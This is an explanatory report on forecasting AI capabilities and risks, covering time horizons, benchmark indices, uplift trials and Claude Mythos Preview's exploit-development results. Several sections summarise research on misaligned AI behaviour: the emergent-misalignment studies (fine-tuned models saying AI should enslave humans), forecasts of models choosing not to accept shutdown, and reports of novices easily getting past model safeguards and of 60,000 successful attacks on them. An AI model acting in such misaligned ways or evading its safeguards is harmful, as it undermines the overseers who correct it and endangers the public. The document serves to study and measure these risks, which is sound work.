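AISI's measurements show how a model could pass a threshold after its release. They use the time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model completes with a given probability (here 80 percent). Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model whose horizon on hacking exercises reaches two hours. In January it tests a new model with 2.5 million tokens per task, gets a horizon of 40 minutes, and releases it. By July computing is cheaper, and an outside group repeats the test with 50 million tokens per task. The horizon is now four hours,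 twice the threshold, without further training.

The dates and the threshold are invented, but AISI measured both horizons on one recent model. If the horizon grows as a power of the token budget, the model would have reached two hours at about 16 million tokens per task. A rule that triggered safeguards at half the threshold would have missed the model in January, because its 40-minute horizon was less than an hour. A rule requiring a retest every six months would also have missed it if the developer had kept the old budget.

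### The limits of governing models alone

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from pretraining or the standard training that follows it. These include better harnesses, more run-time computation, and "asset gain", the improvement from giving a model something its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

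Most company policies and many laws rely on the developer to test a model before release and choose safeguards based on the results. Goemans and colleagues argue that non-model gains weaken this approach in two ways. First, outsiders can try far more methods than any developer, usually at low cost, and successful methods spread freely. Second, extra computation helps weaker models catch up. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Someone blocked by a leading commercial model's safeguards may therefore get what they want from a model that anyone can download.

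They want to keep model testing but add duties for other parties, such as companies that build unusually capable systems on someone else's model, and perhaps cloud providers. Developers, including their own employer, would then share responsibility with others, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what anyone can build on it. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive systems used models at or near the frontier. The harness studies also support the objection, since the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of harness. The evidence on run-time computation is mixed. More computation can raise a released model's ability several times over, but the newest models benefit most. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the most dangerous abilities appear first in frontier models, cheaper ways to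 reach a given ability put it within reach of more people.

Their case is weakest on asset gain, which they admit is very hard to measure. To show that it could be large, they cite Davidson and colleagues as evidence that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in compute. That figure probably comes from the fitted line that produced the gain of 1,700. A direct comparison of models in the same case supports only a gain of more than 67. The data were also scientific papers rather than secrets.

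## From test scores to dangerous abilities and real harm

Better tools and more computing time raise a model's score on existing tests. If nobody has written a test for an ability, forecasters have no scores to extrapolate from.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe. One is that a model that doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous ability arrives. The elicitation gap weakens the first premise. The second holds only if the ability has weaker forms and somebody is measuring them.

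### Early attempts to date dangerous abilities

School mathematics problems range from easy to hard, so even weak models solve some of them, and their scores give forecasters a trend to extend. Dangerous tasks rarely come in such a graded set. Google DeepMind tried to build one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which tested Gemini models on hacking, persuasion, reasoning about their own situation, and self-proliferation (getting the money and computers to keep copies of themselves running).

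The paper's first author described the link between the tests and the threats as "very rough" in a talk that July, *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024). The hacking tests were puzzles that people had written mainly for entertainment and training. Many were easy, none was very hard, and solving even the hardest would not have justified drastic action. A rising score therefore showed that models were improving, but not how far they were from being dangerous.

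Phuong also said that very little work had gone into estimating when a model that fails a test will start to pass. The team proposed measuring how much help the model needs, in bits. If a person picks the best of the model's eight suggestions at some step, that choice supplies three bits, because eight is two to the third power. When none of the model's suggestions are useful, researchers can show it what a human did next and measure how probable it found that action. A model that needs 40 bits of help one year and 25 the next is getting closer to passing, even though it fails the task both times.

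In late 2023 the team asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, when leading models would reach certain critical levels, the points at which Google DeepMind thinks an ability becomes exploitable. The forecasters predicted 2025 or 2027 for some of these levels.

AI models' hacking ability has improved at about that pace. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but in 2025 they began completing expert-level ones, which usually require someone with ten years' experience. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that in December 2026 two OpenAI models completed AISI's simulation of the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The superforecasters' general message, that there were only a few years to prepare, was right for hacking,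 though their dates are hard to mark right or wrong because someone has to judge when an ability becomes exploitable.

Biologists did worse on a more precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top general forecasters when an AI would match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the specialists were wrong by more than five years, even though the test already existed and gave a numerical score.

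### Behaviour that ability scores miss

All these tests measure what a model can do. Harm also depends on what it tends to do, and training can change those tendencies without adding any ability.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect vanished when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. ("Emergent" here means that narrow training had a broad effect. Unlike an emergent ability,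 it has nothing to do with scale.)

Later studies have found the effect at very different rates. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, used the same general procedure as Betley and colleagues. A fine-tuned model answered each of eight questions 150 times, and a second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. After training on harmless statements of aesthetic or scatological preference, 5.9 and 4.5 percent of the coherent answers were misaligned, respectively. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 percent on a broader set of 168 questions, after narrow training on medical, financial or sports data.

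Nobody has found a usable scaling curve for misalignment, though one might help. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. The researchers trained each combination only once, so differences between runs could be hiding a trend. Fine-tuning also made some of the models less capable, and a developer who looked only at ability scores might have thought those models had become safer.

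The effect may also be more fragile than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out superficial differences in the data, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. If the effect is this fragile, it is weaker evidence of a lasting change inside the model. But it is no easier to forecast, because a developer would need to know in advance which minor features of its data matter.

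### From a small test to mass use

A model can also do harm through something it almost never does. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of answering any given request with dangerous instructions. A test with 1,000 requests has a 0.1 percent chance of catching the problem. If users send a million requests, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 percent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks from a small test. Two requests that a model refuses may not be equally safe, because the model might comply with one of them once in 10,000 tries and with the other once in a billion. They call this chance the elicitation probability, and their method extrapolates from the highest ones:

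1. The developer collects a sample of the requests it expects users to make, for example 1,000.
2. It estimates the elicitation probability of each, either by repeating the request many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
3. It takes the ten highest. In a sample of 1,000, the tenth highest shows roughly what the worst of 100 requests would look like, and the highest shows the worst of 1,000.
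4. It fits a curve to them and extends it to the number of requests expected after release.

The curve has this form:

−log Q(n) = A / n^b

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, and A and b are fitted parameters. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

In an invented example, a test of 1,000 requests ranks them by how likely they are to work. The tenth-ranked request works once in a million tries and the top one works once in 10,000. These rates are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so a tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If that pattern continues, two more tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The top request out of 10,000 should therefore work about once in 460 tries, and the top one out of 100,000 about once in 60.

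Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest risk. Across all their settings, including some that started from only 100 requests, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

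Most of these forecasts were about one fixed harmful sentence. Checking for that sentence takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and looked for a keyword. The method was right 75 percent of the time about when the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

They also applied it to behaviour. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant, then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept being shut down. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also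 differ from what a model does when it acts freely.

The method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer mistake, but underestimates it when the test sample lacks a rare kind of request that often succeeds. Attackers look for such requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. Jones and colleagues also never tested more than a thousandfold increase in requests, although widely used models handle billions a day. The method can inform a decision to release a model, but not whether to train it, because it needs a finished model.

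### Whether AI makes people more capable

A model that reliably gives dangerous advice causes harm only if somebody can use the advice. Researchers measure this as uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it.

AI can greatly improve novices' performance on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems, some with access to several 2025 models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did even better, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

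Results were different in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks modelling the steps needed to build a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

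AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate, or that it cut the rate by three-quarters. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold gain. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

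The result surprised forecasters in the opposite direction from the virology test. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict it. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 percent, and superforecasters closest, at 16 percent. So specialists had expected AI to take much longer to do well on a test of virology, and had then expected it to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. (The two surveys used different panels, so these were not necessarily the same people.)

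One explanation is that laboratory skill comes from practice, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second explanation, which is that much of the advice was wrong. On one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 used a plan in their final attempts that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. The other 31 could not have succeeded with the plans they used, though they might have failed at the bench anyway. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

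Trials like this are slow. Preparing this one took four people more than a year. METR (2026) pointed out that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. When models did worse than experts on biology tests, a developer could use the scores to help rule out danger, but now that models do better, the scores can't show whether a model is dangerous. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. This makes sense only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

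### Attackers, defenders and access

The trial tested beginners who had a fully equipped laboratory. It did not test whether AI helps trained specialists, who are already much closer to being able to cause harm, or whether anyone who acquired the skill would want to misuse it. Estimates of harm therefore depend mostly on judgement. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent, then lowered it to 0.2 percent after learning the results. The forecasters' estimate of the risk roughly doubled when they considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25 percent of people succeed with AI and 5 percent without it.

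Defences can matter as much as ability. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the annual risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at only 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders. The experts were judging rare events and had misjudged how soon the abilities would arrive, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

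In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders are already using AI. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research in which AI makes cyber activity faster and larger without replacing the attack methods defenders already know. An organisation that patches its software promptly may be able to cope with this, while one that takes months may not. The same model, with the same test score, could therefore do little damage to a bank and a great deal to a small hospital.

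### If every test score were known in advance

If somebody in 2024 had correctly predicted o3's result on the virology test, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would have risen from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, judging by their answers about what would happen if AI matched the best team. A few months after o3 reached that level, beginners with access to leading models did no better at the core laboratory tasks than beginners without access. The predicted score would have given a government good reason to start work on safeguards, but it would not have shown whether beginners were the people to worry about.

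It would also have lacked any forecast for abilities outside the test, or for how the model would behave after fine-tuning. Filling those gaps requires different measurements rather than better predictions of the same scores. Examples include trials with specialists, tests of behaviour after further training, and records of how quickly defenders respond to real attacks. Researchers can make most of these measurements only once a model exists, and some only after people start using it.

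## Forecasting by trend lines over time

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Many forecasters now leave out compute and plot the best models' scores on a broad measure of ability against their release dates, then extend the line.

Developers often keep training compute secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but release dates are public, so forecasters can still plot scores over time. Because the scores come from finished models, the trend line also includes gains that a pretraining forecast leaves out, such as those from reinforcement learning and better tools. But the line doesn't explain why scores rise. It will hold for as long as the spending, chips and ideas behind it keep growing as they have so far, and the graph doesn't show when that might change.

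Forecasters most often use two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The time horizon has become famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the time horizon the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Any single benchmark is informative for only a short time. Early models all score close to zero on it, and a few years later the leading models all score close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. It resembles item response theory, the statistics examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers:

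score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is model m's ability, D_b is benchmark b's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores on it rise with ability. σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model one unit below scores 27 percent.

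Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method depends on overlap. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one, the fit can compare A with C although they have no test in common. The researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to 1, because otherwise the whole scale could shift or stretch without changing the predicted scores. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. (The published ECI uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at 150.)

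The formula doesn't include dates or compute, but the ability of the leading models still rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (plausible range 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that one number cannot really capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

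### How METR measures a time horizon

An ECI score means little by itself. METR instead expresses ability in human working time, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It works as follows:

1. METR assembles tasks that software can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it used in early 2026 had 228.
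2. It pays skilled people to attempt them, usually about four attempts per task, and averages the times of the successful ones. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure instead.
3. It runs an AI agent on each task six times.
4. It fits a curve to the agent's results and finds the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

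where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. A larger a means a more capable agent, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 0.6. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by 45 percent, and an agent with a 50 percent horizon of five hours has an 80 percent horizon of only about one hour.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time. An agent's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks.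 Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Index ability and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating index ability to the logarithm of the horizon explained 85 percent of the variation. By their conversion, a year of progress at the usual rate multiplies the horizon by 7.6, or a doubling about every four months.

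### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's original finding was that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. It then compared the trends:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
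| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The top right figure uses the original results for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.)

Growth is faster in the later periods with either set of tasks, but the choice of tasks also has a large effect on the estimated rate. When the same models were measured with the revised suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, so the line between them became steeper.

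METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026, using a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, among others, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. The new doubling time is slightly longer than the 89 days in the table, but the tasks changed again, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

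The update also included tasks that software cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because it needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure.

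Even on software tasks, equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models, using a curve rather than a straight line to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises and look the same on METR's graph. The curve also predicted success better on held-out data. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, but a model moving from 4 to 15 minutes may have improved very little, and the gains above half an hour took more improvement than the graph suggests.

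### Testing for acceleration

A noisy trend line can easily appear to bend, so *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested whether assuming a bend improves predictions. The researchers used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over six months.

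On three of the four measures, a single straight line fit the data worse than curves that allowed for accelerating progress. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. It also could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer computation at run time and written-out reasoning, because all three spread within the same few months.

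WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for those conditions. Only a year of its data predates reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. This fits METR's finding about judgment, and the same speed-up may not extend to fields such as laboratory biology.

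### Forecasts and what happened

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then led with about five hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year.

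The main difficulty was choosing which past period's trend to extend. Starting from five hours, the three doubling times in the right-hand column of the table give about 20, 40 and 110 hours after 13 months, at the end of 2026. Cotra's January median was a little above 20 hours.

A working week is about 40 hours, so the result Faisal reported is at the top of Cotra's January range. The March guess may turn out too high, since going from 40 to 100 hours takes almost five months at the current rate. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. Still, a careful forecaster who knew the data well was wrong by a large factor within a year.

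The AI Futures Project made a larger revision in November, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's own contribution to research had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4 percent.

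They accordingly brought forward their forecasts for an AI research system so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, the most bullish of them gave even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

This revision is harder to score than Cotra's because the 1.7 is an estimate, not an observed event. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate of progress would not surprise it, and near the bottom of that range the August forecast would look much less wrong. The project's methods also give different dates. A straight-line extrapolation of the models' research judgment gives mid to late 2027. Extending staff members' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, though the group suspects such reports are too optimistic. Its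 full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7, has a median of February 2027. These dates span well over a year, although they all draw on the recent record of the same few companies.

### The S-curve alternative

Many technologies grow exponentially for a while and then level off. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data matched this pattern at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

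They offered a second version based on an explanation of how ability grows. It treats overall ability as the product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one part levels off, a newer one can keep the total growing almost exponentially. They estimated the inflection points as November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

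Later models have not followed either version. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which the first version put in June 2025. On the original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released shortly before then, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, released shortly after, had a horizon of 138 minutes. The first version therefore implies a ceiling of very roughly four hours. Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling in the month the paper appeared, and by November models had reached about ten times that length. The second version did better but expected a plateau in the second half of 2026, when METR's update still found the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

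Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and the S-curve's error was much smaller partly because they fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They also accepted that a new breakthrough could keep growth going. That makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter could count whatever happened in 2026 as the breakthrough.

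Their warning about the method still holds, even though the predicted dates were wrong. METR makes a related point in explaining why it does not fit S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. By the same reasoning, a good exponential fit cannot rule out a later plateau.

### Why the line does not date a particular ability

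Suppose a government wants to know when AI will be able to break into a certain kind of industrial control system without help. Extending the ECI trend gives an expected score for each future month, but to get a date, the government also needs to know the score at which the ability appears. The same kind of step made it hard to predict task scores from loss. Here that score is usually a guess, because no model yet has the ability.

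Even for existing models, an index score can be a poor guide to performance on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Someone who treats an index score as a measure of how well AI does a real job could therefore be far off. The gap does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly, since those tasks are tidy and self-contained, and METR has long warned that agents do worse on messy work.

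A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on both kinds of work doubled every 3.6 months, real research tasks would trail the extrapolation by 18 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, they would trail it by almost three years. Naam reports that the gap is widening, in which case the delay is not constant. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, although the domains it has studied show similar exponential growth. A forecaster who is right about the growth rate can therefore still be wrong by years about when a specific ability will arrive.

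The trend line also averages over releases, so a single model can differ from it. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a time horizon more than twice as long. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have predicted a horizon of about eight hours, while the measured horizon was 12. The difference is well within the margin of error, but a regulator deals with one model at a time and cannot wait for later releases to even out such differences.

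### When models run out of tests

Trend lines need tests that the best models still fail. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 percent. If a model completes nearly every task, that point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and the plausible range for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted the revised suite, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

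Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. When METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But timing a single 40-hour task properly, with four attempts, would take 160 hours of skilled work. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the others. Errors in judging how long people take therefore become errors in the AI's measured ability, and these errors affect the newest models most.

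Task length may also stop being a good measure of difficulty. Cotra points out that a team can divide a month-long project more easily than an hour of debugging. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, but many large software projects fall between such a collection and a single indivisible job. If agents can divide these projects well, their horizon could rise sharply without much improvement on any one piece.

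The ECI handles this better because its makers can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones. But it is still weak at the top of the scale, where Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have yet done well on them.

For a rule based on these measures, the longest time horizon the tests can measure matters as much as how fast horizons are growing. If a law had required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, METR could not have told a regulator in May 2026 whether a model had reached that threshold.

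## Claude Mythos Preview as a test of the trend

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company released it only to selected partners. It is the clearest recent case of a dangerous ability appearing earlier than expected, and several groups have tried to measure how much earlier.

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in it (vulnerability discovery) and then turn that flaw into unauthorised access (exploit development). In March, Anthropic wrote that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview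 succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

That count makes the change look broader than it was. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, almost every success used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors. It exploited four flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

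### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have" its hacking skills, which they attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, no one could have foreseen these skills even from a full list of what Anthropic meant to teach the model.

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), Beren Millidge speculated, without inside information, that targeted training explained the model's results better than a larger pretraining run. Hacking is almost ideal for reinforcement learning, because there is a huge amount of free software to practise on and it is easy to check whether an attack worked. The model's test results also looked uneven, with enormous gains in hacking, large ones in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas, whereas a larger pretraining run usually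 brings broad but modest gains.

Later evidence counts somewhat against this. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from later in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks either, yet Opus 5 came close to the best Mythos model on several hacking tests. Both statements come from the developer, though, and neither rules out heavy training on closely related skills such as debugging.

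All-or-nothing scoring may also explain part of the unevenness, since an exploit fails unless every step works. ExploitBench, a test from May 2026, makes this visible by dividing the job into 16 graded achievements. Anthropic published these results for four later models:

| Model | Average achievements (of 16) | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
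| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

(The averages come from runs in which the software urged the model to keep trying. The last column counts exploits from all runs.)

Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, completed 66 times as many exploits as Opus 4.8 but averaged only about twice as many achievements, which count partial progress. All-or-nothing scoring therefore greatly exaggerates the jump, though there is still a jump when partial progress counts.

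### The slope ratio

Anthropic also checked whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend in general ability. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its own research, which would show up first as faster progress overall. It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The test works like this:

1. Plot the scores of the Claude models that set a new record against their dates.
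2. Choose a breakpoint at one of the three models before Mythos Preview, and fit one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after.
3. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

A slope ratio of 1 would mean progress continued at the same rate. Anthropic got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

A forecaster's article, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives the slopes behind these figures. Progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the breakpoint is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6. The earlier rate hardly changes, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the later rate, which depends on very few models. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later rate reflects little more than a single two-month step.

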